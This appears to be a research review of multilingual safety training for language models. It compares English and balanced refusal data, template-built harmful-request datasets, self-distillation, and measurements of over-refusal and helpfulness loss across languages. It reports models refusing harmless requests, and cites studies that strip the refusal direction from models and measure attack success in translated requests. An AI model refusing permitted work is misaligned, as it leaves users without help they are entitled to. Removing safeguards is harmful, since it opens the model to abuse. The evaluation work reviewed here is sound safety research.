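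Even for the larger model, the table doesn't isolate the effect of balance. The balanced dataset is twelve times as large as the English one, and each model went through its data three times, so the balanced model also had twelve times as much training. Some of the fall from 9.06% to 0.77% may come from this extra training on refusals. Dataset size is less of a problem when comparing the balanced data with and without English, because leaving English out removed only 8% of the pairs. Doing so raised the larger model's lower-resource rate from 0.77% to 2.86%, but most of that rise came from Polish, where the rate went from 0.6% to 8.3%, so it's weak evidence of a general effect.

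Meta had already trained both starting models to refuse, and other developers had then removed the refusal direction from their activations. DPO may therefore have restored an old ability instead of teaching a new one, which would make transfer from English look easier than it is. This could help explain how 2,889 English pairs made the smaller model much safer in lower-resource languages than Meta's own training had. The test also favoured the new models, because its requests came from the same generator as the training data and covered the same kinds of crime.

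### Equal amounts of data in one language

The same paper contains a cleaner comparison, which changes the language of the training data but holds the quantity fixed. In addition to the English-only version, the team trained eleven versions of the 8-billion-parameter model, each on 2,889 pairs in a single non-English language. The table compares training in the tested language with training in English.

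| Tested language | Trained in the same language (%) | Trained in English (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Polish | 3.43 | 2.04 |
| Czech | 1.24 | 2.41 |
| Slovak | 5.00 | 3.63 |
| Slovenian | 1.57 | 2.09 |
| Lithuanian | 4.96 | 3.41 |
| Latvian | 8.07 | 6.16 |

English pairs worked better than native ones in four of the six languages, including the two Baltic ones. They also transferred best overall, with an average attack success rate of 2.5% across all 12 tested languages, compared with 3.5% after training in French, 8.1% in Polish, 15.1% in Lithuanian and 20.8% in Latvian. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that a model needs safety data in every language. They fit the pretraining view better, since a model seems to learn less from a Latvian example than from an English one, even about Latvian requests.

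The model trained in English had low attack success rates, but it replied in the user's language to only about half of the lower-resource requests, compared with 84% before training and 70% after balanced training. In Slovak, the figure was 23%. A refusal in the wrong language counts as safe, but it's of little use to someone who can't read it. Training on native-language data did not reliably solve the problem either. The model trained in German replied in German only 17% of the time. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which the team tested without further training, had attack success rates below 2% in every language, but it replied in the user's language to only 14% of lower-resource requests, usually giving the same English refusal.

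The 70-billion-parameter model nearly always replied in the right language, so it had to apply what it had learned from English to refusals written in Slovenian. The smaller model could often avoid this by switching languages. That may be why English-only training looked better in the smaller model, though the paper does not test this explanation.

The single-language runs separate language from quantity, but they don't test a mix, and they cover only the smaller model. The RefusEU data would allow a direct test of balance. One copy of the 70-billion-parameter model could train on 2,889 English pairs and another on about 240 pairs in each of the 12 languages. If the second copy's rate in lower-resource languages came close to 0.77%, the mix would explain the improvement, while a rate close to 9% would point to quantity. Starting from a pretrained model that had never learned to refuse would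 be better still.

### Safety data from templates

*How I Aligned Your Model* (October 2026) extends safety data to dozens of languages. It gets past language models' refusals to translate harmful requests by removing the harmful part first. The method works the same way on a harmless question:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| English request | How do I get red wine out of a silk scarf? |
| Template | How do I get [stain] out of [garment]? |
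| Translated template | Wie entferne ich [stain] aus [garment]? |
| General values | Wie entferne ich Kaffee aus einem Hemd? (coffee, a shirt) |
| Local values | Wie entferne ich Rotkohlsaft aus einem Dirndl? (red cabbage juice, a dirndl) |

In the real data, the placeholders replace the words that make a request harmful. Google's Gemma 4 extracts these words, translates the remaining text and writes two paraphrases, which gives three templates. It then fills each template with up to five sets of values, so one English request yields up to 15 harmful requests per language. A different model checks each stage.

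Filling the templates with harmless values can also produce requests that share their wording with the harmful ones but should be answered. The checking model rejected nearly half of the harmless candidates for the training dataset. In the separate test dataset, about three quarters of the rejected candidates were still unsafe.

For localised requests, the template values come from a "cultural card" for each language, which lists relevant groups, organisations, events and institutions. Gemma 4 wrote the cards, and a Gemini model checked them. Only 28% of the training templates could sensibly take a local value, so localised requests make up just 97,120 of the 1.8 million in the dataset.

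The team used 2,000 of the English requests behind this dataset, MSafeTemp, for training and 500 for testing. They kept all variations of a request in the same set, so that no model was tested on a reworded version of a training request. A second test set, built from 200 HarmBench requests, covers 60 languages.

In 11 languages, safety experts who were native or fluent speakers rated a sample of the requests 4.43 out of 5 for naturalness and 4.46 for cultural fit. They agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones, so the over-refusal rates below are probably too high.

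### Eight open models on the new requests

The team tested eight open models before training any of their own. Two of the three Apertus models are versions of the same 8-billion-parameter model. Apertus comes from a Swiss project that includes members of the team. The first four columns of figures come from the HarmBench requests, and the last two come from held-out requests in the style of the training data.

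| Model | English, unsafe (%) | Translated, unsafe (%) | Localised, unsafe (%) | Harmless, refused (%) | Held-out English, unsafe (%) | Held-out translated, unsafe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 31.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5 | 4.2 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0 | 13.7 | 11.9 | 4.6 | 2.8 | 10.7 |
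| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 7.7 | 6.7 | 5.6 |
| Apertus 8B | 8.5 | 10.1 | 12.2 | 10.2 | 4.3 | 10.5 |
| Apertus 70B | 8.5 | 13.0 | 6.0 | 5.3 | 3.2 | 14.2 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 25.1 | 0.7 | 2.8 |

The differences between Olmo, Llama and Qwen3.5 described earlier also appeared on the held-out requests. The Apertus models were less safe in translation on both sets. Gemma was safer in translation on one set and less safe on the other, so even the direction of a safety gap can depend on the requests. The English HarmBench figures are imprecise because 6.5% of 200 requests is only 13 unsafe answers.

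A low attack success rate sometimes came from refusing too much. For example, gpt-oss-20b refused 45.1% of the harmless held-out requests. Qwen3.5 came closest to combining a low attack success rate with a low over-refusal rate, although its over-refusal rate rose from 3.5% to 17.0% on the held-out requests. The grader for these tests belongs to the same model family as gpt-oss-20b and might favour it.

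In a paired comparison, localising a translated request lowered the attack success rate for most models but raised it for Apertus 8B and Olmo. When the wording stayed fixed and only the values changed, local and general values led to unsafe answers about equally often, but not always on the same requests. If each kind led to unsafe answers on 100 requests, about 60 of those requests would be the same.

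*How I Aligned Your Model* concludes that localised requests reveal failures that translation misses. This is true of individual requests, but replacing one general value in a request template with another might also have revealed such failures. On the held-out set, most unsafe answers came from templates that were unsafe with some values and safe with others, so the models were sensitive to small changes of any kind. Showing that local content matters would require comparing the disagreement between local and general values with the disagreement between two sets of general values.

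### Training on the template data

The team then trained four smaller models using the supervised and DPO stages described earlier. The results are for HarmBench requests across languages, and the maths scores are from GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems.

| Model | Unsafe, before (%) | Unsafe, supervised (%) | Unsafe, after DPO (%) | Harmless refused, before (%) | Harmless refused, supervised (%) | Harmless refused, after DPO (%) | Maths, before (%) | Maths, after DPO (%) |
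|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 10.3 | 13.4 | 6.3 | 63.3 | 51.4 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 2.3 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 23.2 | 13.5 | 6.0 | 80.2 | 72.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5 | 4.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 28.4 | 19.8 | 83.0 | 76.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 14.1 | 5.3 | 84.0 | 68.5 |

All four models ended with attack success rates below 3%. In the three models that started with high rates, supervised training accounted for most of the drop but also raised over-refusal, sharply in Olmo. DPO brought over-refusal back down. Both Apertus models ended up refusing fewer harmless requests than before training, while Olmo still refused seven times as many as before. Llama looks almost unchanged in the table, but its refusal rate on OR-Bench, an outside test of over-refusal, rose from 4.6% to 24.8%. About 20% of the requests in that test should be refused, according to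 the team's grader, so a rate of zero would not be ideal.

The loss in mathematics ranged from 7 points in Olmo to almost 16 in Llama. The team suspects that the general instruction data mixed in with the safety data caused it. If they're right, a better mix could avoid much of the loss without giving up the safety gains. General knowledge declined less, though Llama lost 8 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test.

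The training data covered 44 languages, so at least 16 of the 60 test languages were new to the models. The paper reports that safety improved almost as much in the new languages as in the trained ones. This is good evidence of cross-lingual transfer, so a developer may not need to cover every language to protect its speakers.

Other tests support the gains less clearly. On the human-written requests from Aakanksha and colleagues, all four models improved, but their rates were already about 2% or less before training. On a multilingual toxicity test, Olmo and Apertus 1.5 improved, while Llama and the original Apertus got slightly worse. The large reductions were thus measured on requests made by the same method as the training data.

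These results come from comparing each model with itself before training. They show that training on a large multilingual dataset works, but an English dataset of the same size might have achieved some of the same improvement. This is more plausible because the models also did well in languages that weren't in the dataset, which shows that refusals can spread from one language to another.

### Adding other languages to English data

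*Who Bridges Safety?* (August 2026) compares English-only training with training that also includes translations into other languages. Its method changes only a small part of the model. The team finds neurons that contribute to refusing harmful requests but not to ordinary answers. They then link neurons in neighbouring layers if they tend to be active together or if changing one changes the other. They call the linked neurons a safety pathway, and the pathway for English partly overlaps with those for other languages.

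The overlapping neurons contribute to refusal. When the team replaced their activations with their average values on harmless requests, the attack success rate against Llama 3.1 8B on AdvBench requests translated into the other languages rose from 31% to 53%. Doing the same to an equal number of randomly chosen neurons left the rate at 31%. Training then updates only the neurons in the English pathway, which hold less than 1% of the model's parameters.

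For Gemma 2 9B, the two kinds of data had these average attack success rates:

| Training data | AdvBench (%) | MultiJail (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.80 | 12.32 |
| English | 1.16 | 3.87 |
| English and other languages | 0.19 | 2.29 |

Training on English examples alone achieved about three quarters of the total reduction on AdvBench and 84% of it on MultiJail. Adding the other languages improved the results further, but translating English examples normally also makes the dataset larger, and the paper doesn't give the dataset sizes. The further improvement could therefore come from the additional languages or from the additional examples.

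Gemma's results in languages left out of the training data are better evidence of transfer. On MultiJail, its attack success rate in the omitted language fell from 13.7% to 2.9% for Nepali, from 10.2% to 1.9% for Korean and from 13.0% to 7.3% for Bengali. The exact figures may be unreliable, because another table in the paper gives the Bengali rate before training as 20.3%, not 13.0%.

It's less certain that the choice of neurons explains these gains. In Llama, training a random set of neurons of the same size cut the average MultiJail rate from 31.9% to 9.0%, while training the pathway cut it to 5.0%. In Gemma, training random neurons helped little, but LoRA, a standard method that trains a small set of added parameters, matched the pathway method at 2.5%. The pathway method was clearly better only in Qwen3 8B, with 8.3% compared with 24.9% for LoRA. For the other two models, a developer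 could get most of the benefit from simpler training on the same data.

### Learning from the model's own English answers

Most of these methods need a good answer to every training request, often in every training language. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, avoid this by using one copy of a model, the teacher, to train another copy, the student. The student receives a harmful request in Bengali, for example. The teacher receives the same request with its English version and an instruction to reason in English before answering in Bengali. The English version tends to trigger the model's existing safeguards, and the student learns to respond the same way without it.

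The student learns by matching the teacher's probabilities for each next token. For a request $x$, its English version $x_{\text{en}}$ and an answer $y$ of $L$ tokens, training makes this quantity small:

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} w_t \, D\big(p_S(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_T(\cdot \mid x, x_{\text{en}}, y_{<t})\big)$$

$p_S$ and $p_T$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities, $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far, and $D$ measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ. The formula omits the teacher's instruction for brevity. Either copy can write the answer $y$, and both versions of the method worked well.

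The weight $w_t$ concentrates training on the tokens where the student most needs correcting. It is the teacher's confidence multiplied by the probability that the student gives to anything other than the teacher's first choice, rescaled over the whole answer. If the teacher's confidence is 0.9 and the student gives the teacher's choice a probability of 0.1, the weight before rescaling is 0.9 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.81. If the student already gives it 0.9, the weight is only 0.09. Tokens that begin a refusal often have high weights, as in the first case. Most of the improvement came without the weighting, however. Llama 3 8B's failure rate on MultiJail fell from 21.2% before training to 3.3% without it and 2.0% with it.

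Qin and colleagues trained only on requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, but tested ten languages. They counted invalid answers as failures as well as unsafe ones, so their failure rates are not attack success rates in the sense used here. In the table, self-distillation means that the student writes the answers. All the training methods used the same amount of data.

| Llama 3 8B on MultiJail | Average failure rate (%) | Bengali, trained (%) | Swahili, not trained (%) | Javanese, not trained (%) |
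|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21.2 | 14.0 | 69.5 | 39.4 |
| Supervised training | 8.5 | 1.6 | 50.8 | 6.4 |
| DPO | 8.4 | 1.6 | 53.3 | 6.7 |
| Self-distillation | 2.0 | 2.2 | 4.1 | 5.1 |

All three methods worked in Bengali, but only self-distillation worked in Swahili. The training languages and the amount of data were the same, so the training method can matter as much as the data mix. But the comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because supervised training evidently damaged this model. It cut the model's score on a multilingual knowledge test from 48% to 18%, which is worse than guessing among four options, while self-distillation left the score at 48%.

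Self-distillation is also cheap because it needs no written answers. Using GPT-4o to write the answers for supervised training cost about $650, and the pairs for DPO cost about $1,200. Self-distillation does need well-translated requests and a model that already refuses reliably in a high-resource language. That language doesn't have to be English, since Qwen3 8B improved almost as much with Chinese as the teacher language.

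Qwen3 8B's failure rate in Swahili fell only from 94.9% to 63.8% in the version where the teacher writes the answers. Most of the remaining failures were invalid answers: after training, 57.1% of its answers were invalid and 6.7% were unsafe. The model reasoned safely in English but then failed to write a sensible reply in Swahili, and safety data alone are unlikely to fix this.

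## What multilingual safety training costs in helpfulness

A model that refuses harmful requests equally often in two languages can still refuse more harmless requests in one of them. Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, tested four open models in English and five Indian languages. When told in a note that they were taking a safety test, the models refused about 88% of harmful requests in English and 89% in the Indian languages. But they also refused 11.3% of everyday harmless requests in the Indian languages, compared with 2.8% in English.

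Refusals are the easiest loss of helpfulness to see. A model might also answer a question in Korean but leave out steps that it would include in English. Either safety training or poor Korean ability could cause this. To tell which, researchers have to compare the model with a version that has had no safety training.

### Safety Cost

Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, approximated this comparison by pairing each of four open models with a copy that had the refusal direction removed from its parameters. This removal stops most refusals without further training. They call the released model "aligned" and the ablated copy "unaligned". Both versions answered 300 harmless requests that sound sensitive, in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. The requests came in equal numbers from XSTest, OR-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, a subset of OR-Bench whose requests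 come closest to being harmful. GPT-4o translated them, and GPT-5-mini judged which of the two answers was more helpful.

The Safety Cost in a language $L$ is how often the judge prefers the unaligned answer. The marginal Safety Cost is the difference from English:

$$\text{Cost}_L = P(\text{unaligned} \succ \text{aligned} \mid L) \qquad \text{MSC}_L = \text{Cost}_L - \text{Cost}_{\text{English}}$$

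A tie counts as half. Here is a made-up example with 100 requests per language:

| | English | Korean |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned answer preferred | 50 | 35 |
| Tie | 20 | 20 |
| Unaligned answer preferred | 30 | 45 |
| Safety Cost | 40% | 55% |

The marginal Safety Cost of Korean is 15 percentage points. A Safety Cost of 50% means that neither version is more helpful overall, so despite the metric's name, the English figure of 40% means that the judge preferred the aligned model on balance.

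The next table gives the real results, averaged over the three sets of requests.

| Language | Llama 3.3 70B (%) | Qwen2.5 72B (%) | Gemma 3 27B (%) | Qwen3 32B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50.1 | 28.4 | 17.5 | 57.4 |
| Chinese | 44.1 | 34.0 | 33.6 | 55.6 |
| Vietnamese | 51.9 | 40.0 | 37.6 | 47.0 |
| Arabic | 54.7 | 41.4 | 36.9 | 44.1 |
| Korean | 53.9 | 40.6 | 37.6 | 43.8 |
| Thai | 48.9 | 40.9 | 38.6 | 45.0 |

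Yoon and colleagues conclude that safety training consistently reduces helpfulness more for people who don't use English. That is true of Qwen2.5 and Gemma, where the measured loss averages 11 and 19 points higher in the other languages than in English. In Llama the average difference is under one point, and in Qwen3 the loss is highest in English. Even in Qwen2.5 and Gemma, every figure is below 50%, so the judge preferred the aligned model in all six languages, but by a smaller margin outside English.

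The paper suggests that Thai does relatively well in Llama because Meta officially supports it. But Meta also supports French, and in the paper's full results Llama's loss of helpfulness in French is 60%, higher than in any language in the table.

### Three patterns, with uneven support

To compare lost helpfulness with added protection, Yoon and colleagues also measured Safety Gain, the unaligned copy's rate of unsafe answers on MultiJail minus the aligned model's. They report a "double penalty" for most languages other than English, with a lower Safety Gain and a greater loss of helpfulness.

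The clearest case is Llama in Arabic, where the aligned model gave unsafe answers to 15.2% of harmful requests, compared with 7.9% in English, and the loss in helpfulness was 4.6 points larger. For Gemma, the two languages differed greatly in lost helpfulness but little in protection, with unsafe rates of 8.3% in Arabic and 5.4% in English, a difference of nine answers out of 315. Safety Gain can also be misleading. Qwen2.5 had a lower gain in Thai than in English, which counts as weaker protection, but it gave unsafe answers about half as often in Thai (3.2%, compared with 6.7% in English). The gain was lower because the unaligned copy was also safer in Thai.

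In the second pattern, the model loses little helpfulness because its safety behaviour never engages. The paper gives this explanation for Qwen3, and it fits Korean, where Qwen3 refused fewer borderline requests and gave more unsafe answers than in English (10.2% versus 6.7%). It doesn't fit Chinese, where the unsafe rate was only 3.5%. The paper also appears to mix results for Qwen3 with its reasoning switched on and off, so its refusals and loss of helpfulness are hard to compare.

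The third pattern is a greater loss of helpfulness for a similar gain in safety, even in a high-resource language. In Chinese, the Safety Gains of Gemma and Qwen2.5 were within a point of those in English, but their helpfulness losses were 16.1 and 5.6 points larger. Llama was an exception and lost less helpfulness in Chinese than in English.

### Refusals and thinner answers

On OR-Bench-Hard, refusals explain much of the extra cost. The aligned models refused these shares of the requests, while the unaligned copies never refused more than 5%:

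| Language | Llama 3.3 70B (%) | Qwen2.5 72B (%) | Gemma 3 27B (%) | Qwen3 32B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10 | 12 | 22 | 17 |
| Chinese | 10 | 25 | 37 | 22 |
| Vietnamese | 19 | 26 | 53 | 16 |
| Arabic | 14 | 25 | 46 | 14 |
| Korean | 11 | 25 | 33 | 9 |
| Thai | 7 | 16 | 41 | 10 |

Gemma's Safety Cost on the same requests was 24% in English and 54% in Vietnamese, almost identical to its refusal rates. Some of these refusals may be reasonable, such as those to a request for historical examples of homemade explosives and how people made them. GPT-5-mini was instructed to ignore policy and prefer the answer that gave more information, so even justified refusals counted toward Safety Cost.

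Models rarely refused the ordinary OR-Bench requests. Gemma refused 1% in English and 6% in Korean, yet its loss in helpfulness was 7.5% in English and 33.0% in Korean. Refusals can account for only about 5 points of the roughly 25-point gap between the two languages, so the rest must come from differences between actual answers.

Yoon and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to classify the reasons for the judge's preferences when both the aligned model and its unaligned copy had answered. The most common reasons were that one answer gave more usable steps or covered more ground, followed by accuracy and clarity. In one example, about testing security cameras, the aligned model listed 10 checks and the unaligned copy 14. Yoon and colleagues infer that safety training makes answers less informative. However, the reasons cover preferences in both directions, and the judge mostly preferred the aligned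 answers in Gemma and Qwen2.5, so many of the reasons may describe what was better about the aligned answer. The judge was also instructed to reward informative answers, so it isn't surprising that this was the main reason it gave.

### Whether an ablated copy is a fair comparison

Removing the refusal direction can also damage a model's other abilities. On a multilingual test of general abilities, Gemma's score fell from 66.0 to 62.2, while Llama's hardly changed. The damage was similar across languages, though in Gemma it was slightly greater outside English. That would make the unaligned copy's answers worse in those languages and lower their Safety Cost, so it can't explain why their Safety Cost is higher.

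A more revealing check used 300 ordinary, non-sensitive requests. If safety behaviour causes the extra loss of helpfulness outside English, that loss should disappear on these requests. The average difference from English fell from 10.9 points to −0.1 in Qwen2.5 and from 19.3 to 6.2 in Gemma, so most of the gap seems to depend on requests sounding sensitive. But in Chinese, Qwen2.5's extra loss was 7.1 points on the ordinary requests, higher than the 5.6 on the sensitive ones. Gemma is therefore the only model with good evidence for the third pattern.

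The unaligned Gemma's answers were typically 29% shorter than the aligned model's in English, but about the same length in the other languages. This probably made the unaligned model look worse in English and exaggerated the disparity. When Yoon and colleagues compared only answers of similar length, the average difference fell to 13.3 points in Gemma and 8.0 in Qwen2.5, which is still substantial.

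The ablated copy also differs from a model that never had safety training. Llama's copy gave unsafe answers to only about a third of the MultiJail requests, while Gemma's did so for over 80%. If safety training made a model's answers vaguer without involving the refusal direction, both versions would give vaguer answers, and comparing them would not reveal the problem. The method might be less reliable in low-resource languages. According to *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Wang and colleagues' study left it unclear whether the misalignment seen in Yoruba is specific to that language or typical of low-resource languages. None of the six languages here is low-resource by the usual cut-offs, although the paper puts Thai in that group.

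### Two models trained from the same base

To avoid ablation, Yoon and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen3-8B from its pretrained base. Both were trained on 60,000 instruction examples, split equally among the six languages. One version got 20,000 more examples of the same kind, with no safety content, and the other got 20,000 safety examples, all in English. The table compares the resulting Safety Costs with those from the ablated Qwen3 32B. It omits Korean because the small models often wrote broken Korean.

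| Language | Trained 8B pair (%) | Ablated 32B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 57.9 | 57.4 |
| Chinese | 41.5 | 55.6 |
| Vietnamese | 43.8 | 47.0 |
| Arabic | 41.4 | 44.1 |
| Thai | 39.5 | 45.0 |

English, rather than the other languages, had the largest loss of helpfulness in both columns, though in the ablated Qwen3 its loss was only 1.8 points above that of Chinese. The two methods agree, which is some reassurance about ablation, but the evidence that speakers of other languages lose more still comes entirely from ablated copies of Gemma and Qwen2.5.

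The experiment also shows that when all the safety data are in English, helpfulness falls mainly in English, even if the instruction data are balanced across languages. So a lack of safety data in Korean or Arabic is unlikely to explain why Gemma and Qwen2.5 are less helpful in those languages. Perhaps they learned to refuse in these languages but saw too few harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones to learn when refusal is unnecessary. Over-refusal dropped when Apertus was trained on multilingual safety data with harmless examples, which is consistent with this explanation, though nobody has tested it on Gemma or Qwen2.5.

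The comparison is less clean than Yoon and colleagues suggest, because the two versions differ in the language of a quarter of their training data as well as in its safety content. Outside English, the judge preferred the version with safety training, which is odd if safety training reduces helpfulness. The English examples may have contained fuller answers. Yoon and colleagues also don't report how often either version gave unsafe answers, so safety training may have largely preserved helpfulness outside English while adding little protection there. Two more versions would help, one with the 20,000 safety examples spread over all six languages and one with 20,000 English examples unrelated to safety.

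### Translation and the judge

Translation can make a harmless request sound harmful, as with "kill the lights", and half of the XSTest sample depends on words with two meanings or on figures of speech. *CSSBench* (2026), a Chinese safety test, warns that literal translations of some XSTest requests read like survey questions, so models may be refusing because of the odd wording. Both versions of a model see the same translation, but if it makes a request sound more dangerous, only the aligned one is likely to refuse. Native speakers rated the Korean and Chinese translations about 4.8 out of 5 for meaning and 4.3 to 4.4 for naturalness, so this is a minor worry in those two languages. Cohere took a safer approach for its own model. According to *Command A* (2025), the team collected over-refusal requests with multilingual annotators, translated the English set into each language, then refined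 it and added more natural requests.

The judge, GPT-5-mini, was fairly reliable. When it and a native speaker both picked a winner, they agreed in 88 to 93% of cases in English, Korean and Chinese, though each language had only one annotator. A stronger judge, GPT-5.2, found slightly smaller gaps in the same order. Translating the answers into English before judging them changed the average by less than a point. Sample size is a bigger limit. With 300 requests per language, Gemma's differences are too large to be chance, but most of Llama's could be. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), which translated parts of 50 harmless XSTest requests, even differences of 8 points could have been chance.

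### Over-refusal in other tests

Everyday requests avoid the question of whether a refusal was justified. Garg and colleagues measured these refusal rates without telling the models about a test:

| Model | English (%) | Hindi (%) | Bengali (%) | Tamil (%) | Telugu (%) | Kannada (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 12.5 | 14.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 2.5 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 9.0 | 15.0 | 11.1 |
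| Qwen3 32B | 1.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| Sarvam-M | 1.5 | 4.0 | 8.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |

All four models refused more often in every Indian language than in English, even Qwen3, which had its highest Safety Cost in English. But Kanepajs and colleagues found no link between a language's web share and refusals of harmless requests in EU languages. The Indian figures may be somewhat too high, because the grader counted any answer without real help as a refusal. A native Telugu speaker rejected 68 of 320 labels for answers to harmful and harmless requests in that language. In all 68 cases, the grader had labeled the answer a refusal, but the speaker considered it compliant.

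Over-refusal can also accompany better protection. Ning, Gu and colleagues (2025) found in *LinguaSafe* that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was safer in Arabic and Thai than in English but also oversensitive in both. Their oversensitivity rate averages how often a model refuses harmless borderline requests and how often it labels harmless text as unsafe. They suggest that the model had too little borderline training data in these languages, which is similar to the possible explanation for Gemma.

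Outright refusals of ordinary questions seem rare in newer commercial models. In *HealMed* (2026), a test of medical questions in nine languages, GPT-4o refused 2.0% of questions in Zulu and none in English. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% overall, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none.

For low-resource languages, misunderstanding may be the bigger problem. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 100 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, in English and six African languages. The table shows results for four of the models, with the African languages averaged.

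| Model | English: answered (%) | English: refused (%) | English: off-target (%) | African: answered (%) | African: refused (%) | African: off-target (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 72 | 12 | 24 | 59 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38 | 46 | 16 | 30 | 42 | 28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47 | 41 | 12 | 38 | 24 | 39 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 41 | 48 | 11 | 28 | 39 | 32 |

The refusal rates are surprisingly high, even in English, and the automatic grader may be one reason. On harmful requests, its labels matched those of native speakers 80% of the time in Swahili but only 57% in Amharic. The comparison between languages is still informative. All eight models refused less often in the African languages than in English, but six of them also answered noticeably fewer requests, because more of their replies didn't address what was asked. In Yoruba, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused only 15% of the harmless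 requests, but 46% of its replies were off-target.

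## What changing the language mix of pretraining has achieved

Safety data can teach a model to refuse, but they do little for a model that misreads the question, as Claude Haiku 4.5 often did in Yoruba. More pretraining text in Yoruba might improve both comprehension and refusal. Researchers know fairly well how a language's share of the pretraining data affects how well a model predicts text in that language, but they know much less about the effect on refusal. No published study appears to have changed the language shares in pretraining, kept the safety training the same and measured refusals, so the evidence is indirect.

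### More text, filtering and sampling

Developers can raise a language's share of pretraining data by finding or making more text in it. In *BYOL*, Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues (2026) did both for Māori and Chichewa, a language of Malawi. They took web pages in each language from FineWeb2, a cleaned collection based on Common Crawl, and added machine translations of English educational pages. They used a large language model to rewrite the text for clarity, and they removed toxic and harmful material. They recommend this approach for languages with between 5 million and 2 billion words in FineWeb2. For languages with fewer words, such as Inuktitut, they instead translate the user's request into English and the answer back.

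Filtering changes the mix too. If a developer discards half of the English pages and keeps all the Chichewa ones, Chichewa's share nearly doubles. But removing harmful pages could make a model worse at recognising harmful requests in Chichewa if it leaves almost no Chichewa text about crime in the training data.

The third method leaves the corpus alone and draws from it unevenly. If $p_i$ is a language's share of the corpus, the developer samples it with share

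$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_j p_j^{\alpha}}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the model sees the languages in their original proportions, and with $\alpha = 0$ it sees equal amounts of each. Values in between favour the smaller languages. Here is the calculation for three languages with $\alpha = 0.3$:

| Share of the corpus (%) | $p^{0.3}$ | Share after sampling (%) | Change in sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
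| 90 | 0.969 | 61 | 0.68 times |
| 9.9 | 0.500 | 31 | 3.2 times |
| 0.1 | 0.126 | 8 | 79 times |

The smallest language gains enormously, while the largest loses about a third of its share.

### What repetition and a larger share do to loss

Sampling a language more heavily doesn't create new text in it. Suppose the corpus has a trillion tokens and the model trains on a trillion. If the smallest language has 1 billion tokens and heavier sampling raises its share of training to 79 billion, the model trains on the same text 79 times.

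Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, estimated how much such repetition is worth. They ran 774 training experiments with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters, using text in more than 400 languages. In their formula, $D$ tokens drawn from a supply of $U$ different tokens are worth

$$S(D; U) = U\left[1 + \frac{1 - e^{-\lambda(D/U - 1)}}{\lambda}\right]$$

once $D$ exceeds $U$. The constant $\lambda$ sets how quickly repetition loses its value. With an illustrative $\lambda$ of 0.1, five passes through the text are worth 4.3 times the original supply, 20 passes are worth 9.5 times, and 79 passes are worth 11 times, which is also the limit. Longpre and colleagues saw these diminishing returns in Hindi and Swahili, where their models had to repeat the data many times.

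This effective amount of data then determines the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token:

$$\text{loss} = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D_{\text{eff}}^{\,b}}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters, and $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited data and parameters. $D_{\text{eff}}$ is the amount of text in the language itself plus the text in other languages, weighted by how much they help. The other letters are constants fitted to the experiments.

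If $b$ were 0.3 and other languages made no difference, the sampling in the example would cut the last term by about half for the smallest language ($11^{-0.3} \approx 0.49$) and raise it by about 12% for the largest. Rebalancing therefore helps the small language more than it hurts the large one, until extra passes over the small language's text stop adding anything. Beyond that point, a higher share only takes text away from the other languages.

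### Competition between languages

Languages also compete for a model's limited number of parameters. Researchers call this the curse of multilinguality. Longpre and colleagues measured it by varying the number of languages, $K$, and giving each an equal amount of text, $D_t$:

$$\text{loss} = L_{\infty} + A\frac{K^{0.11}}{N^{a}} + B\frac{K^{-0.04}}{D_t^{\,b}}$$

The positive exponent means that each added language uses up some of the model's capacity. The negative one means that training on one language also improves the model in others, so slightly less text is needed for each. To go from 10 languages to 40 without the model getting worse at any of them, a developer would need about 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the total text, or 32% less text per language. Training would take about 3.8 times as much computation. This estimate doesn't account for repeated text, so it's probably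 optimistic for languages that have little text.

How much one language helps another depends on the pair. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages, and languages that share a script or a family tended to help each other more. Urdu and Pashto did badly with every partner. Refusal training may follow a similar pattern. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, attack success rates under the same training were similar between Polish and Czech, and between Portuguese and Spanish.

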